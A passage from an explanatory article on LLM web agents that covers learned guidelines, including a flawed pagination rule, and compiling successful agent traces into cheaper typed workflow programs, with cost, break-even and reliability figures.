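A high support count doesn't make a guideline correct, either. One popular guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it mistook the first five items for the last page and missed the rest. The researchers rewrote the guideline by hand so that the agent sets the limit itself and continues until a page comes back empty. A web agent reading an order list could make the same mistake by stopping at the first short page.

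The full set of guidelines also increased DeepSeek's token use by 78%. A set of 47 guidelines, each based on at least two lessons, produced well over half of the gain and increased token use by 27%. None of these tests used websites, where pages already fill much of the prompt, so a web agent may have room for fewer guidelines.

### Storing a program instead of advice

If users make the same kind of request again and again, the agent may not need advice at all. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, have a language model turn several successful attempts into a program that runs without the agent. The program is a graph of steps, and each step has one of three types:

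- **EXECUTE** runs ordinary code, such as a calculation or a call to an app.
- **DECIDE** asks a model to choose from a fixed set of options, or to give a score or probability.
- **GENERATE** asks a model to write free text, which can never determine the next step.

Their tests used AppWorld, but the idea is easy to picture in the WebArena shop. For the question "When was the last time I bought shampoo", the graph could look like this:

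```
1. EXECUTE  open the full order list, newest first
2. EXECUTE  read the items in the next order
            no orders left -> report that there is none
3. DECIDE   which of these items is a shampoo, or none?
            none -> back to step 2
4. EXECUTE  report the date of this order
```

A model is needed only to recognise a shampoo among product names.

García-Carrasco and colleagues used 46 successful attempts to compile programs for three kinds of request: following artists of a certain genre, moving an alarm, and removing songs by release date. On 30 new cases, the programs completed all 30, and the agent that had produced the attempts completed 29. The median program run cost $0.000023 and took 0.6 seconds, compared with $0.002276 and 46 seconds for the agent. Most of the saving came from not rereading the history at every step. The programs sent an average of 452 tokens to a model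 per run, compared with about 90,000 for the agent.

Each program took three to five minutes to compile. To find when it pays for itself, let C be the cost of the original attempts and the compiling, a the cost of one run by the agent, and r the cost of one run of the program. The number of runs needed is

N = C / (a − r)

For the song request, C was $0.126, a was $0.0041 and r was zero because the program needed no model, so it would break even after 31 runs. The alarms took 41 runs to break even and the artists 50. A request that comes up only a few times is cheaper to leave to the agent.

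A program compiled from a single attempt often failed on new cases. With one example, the alarm program completed 4 of 10 new cases and the song program completed 2 of 10, because the compiler treated details of that example as part of the procedure. With three examples, both programs completed all 10.

The new cases were also fairly easy. Every test request had already appeared in the examples with the same wording, and only the user's data was new. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. The researchers chose the program for each request themselves, so a working system would still need to recognise which requests a program covers and send the rest to an agent.

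Unlike in AppWorld, a web page can change between the original attempt and the next run. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe two related systems that deal with real interfaces. Skill-DisCo turns successful attempts into tested functions that the agent can call, which raised success on WebArena and reduced token use. PreAct replays an attempt on a graphical interface 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent. It checks the screen as it goes, and the agent takes over if the screen doesn't match the expected state.
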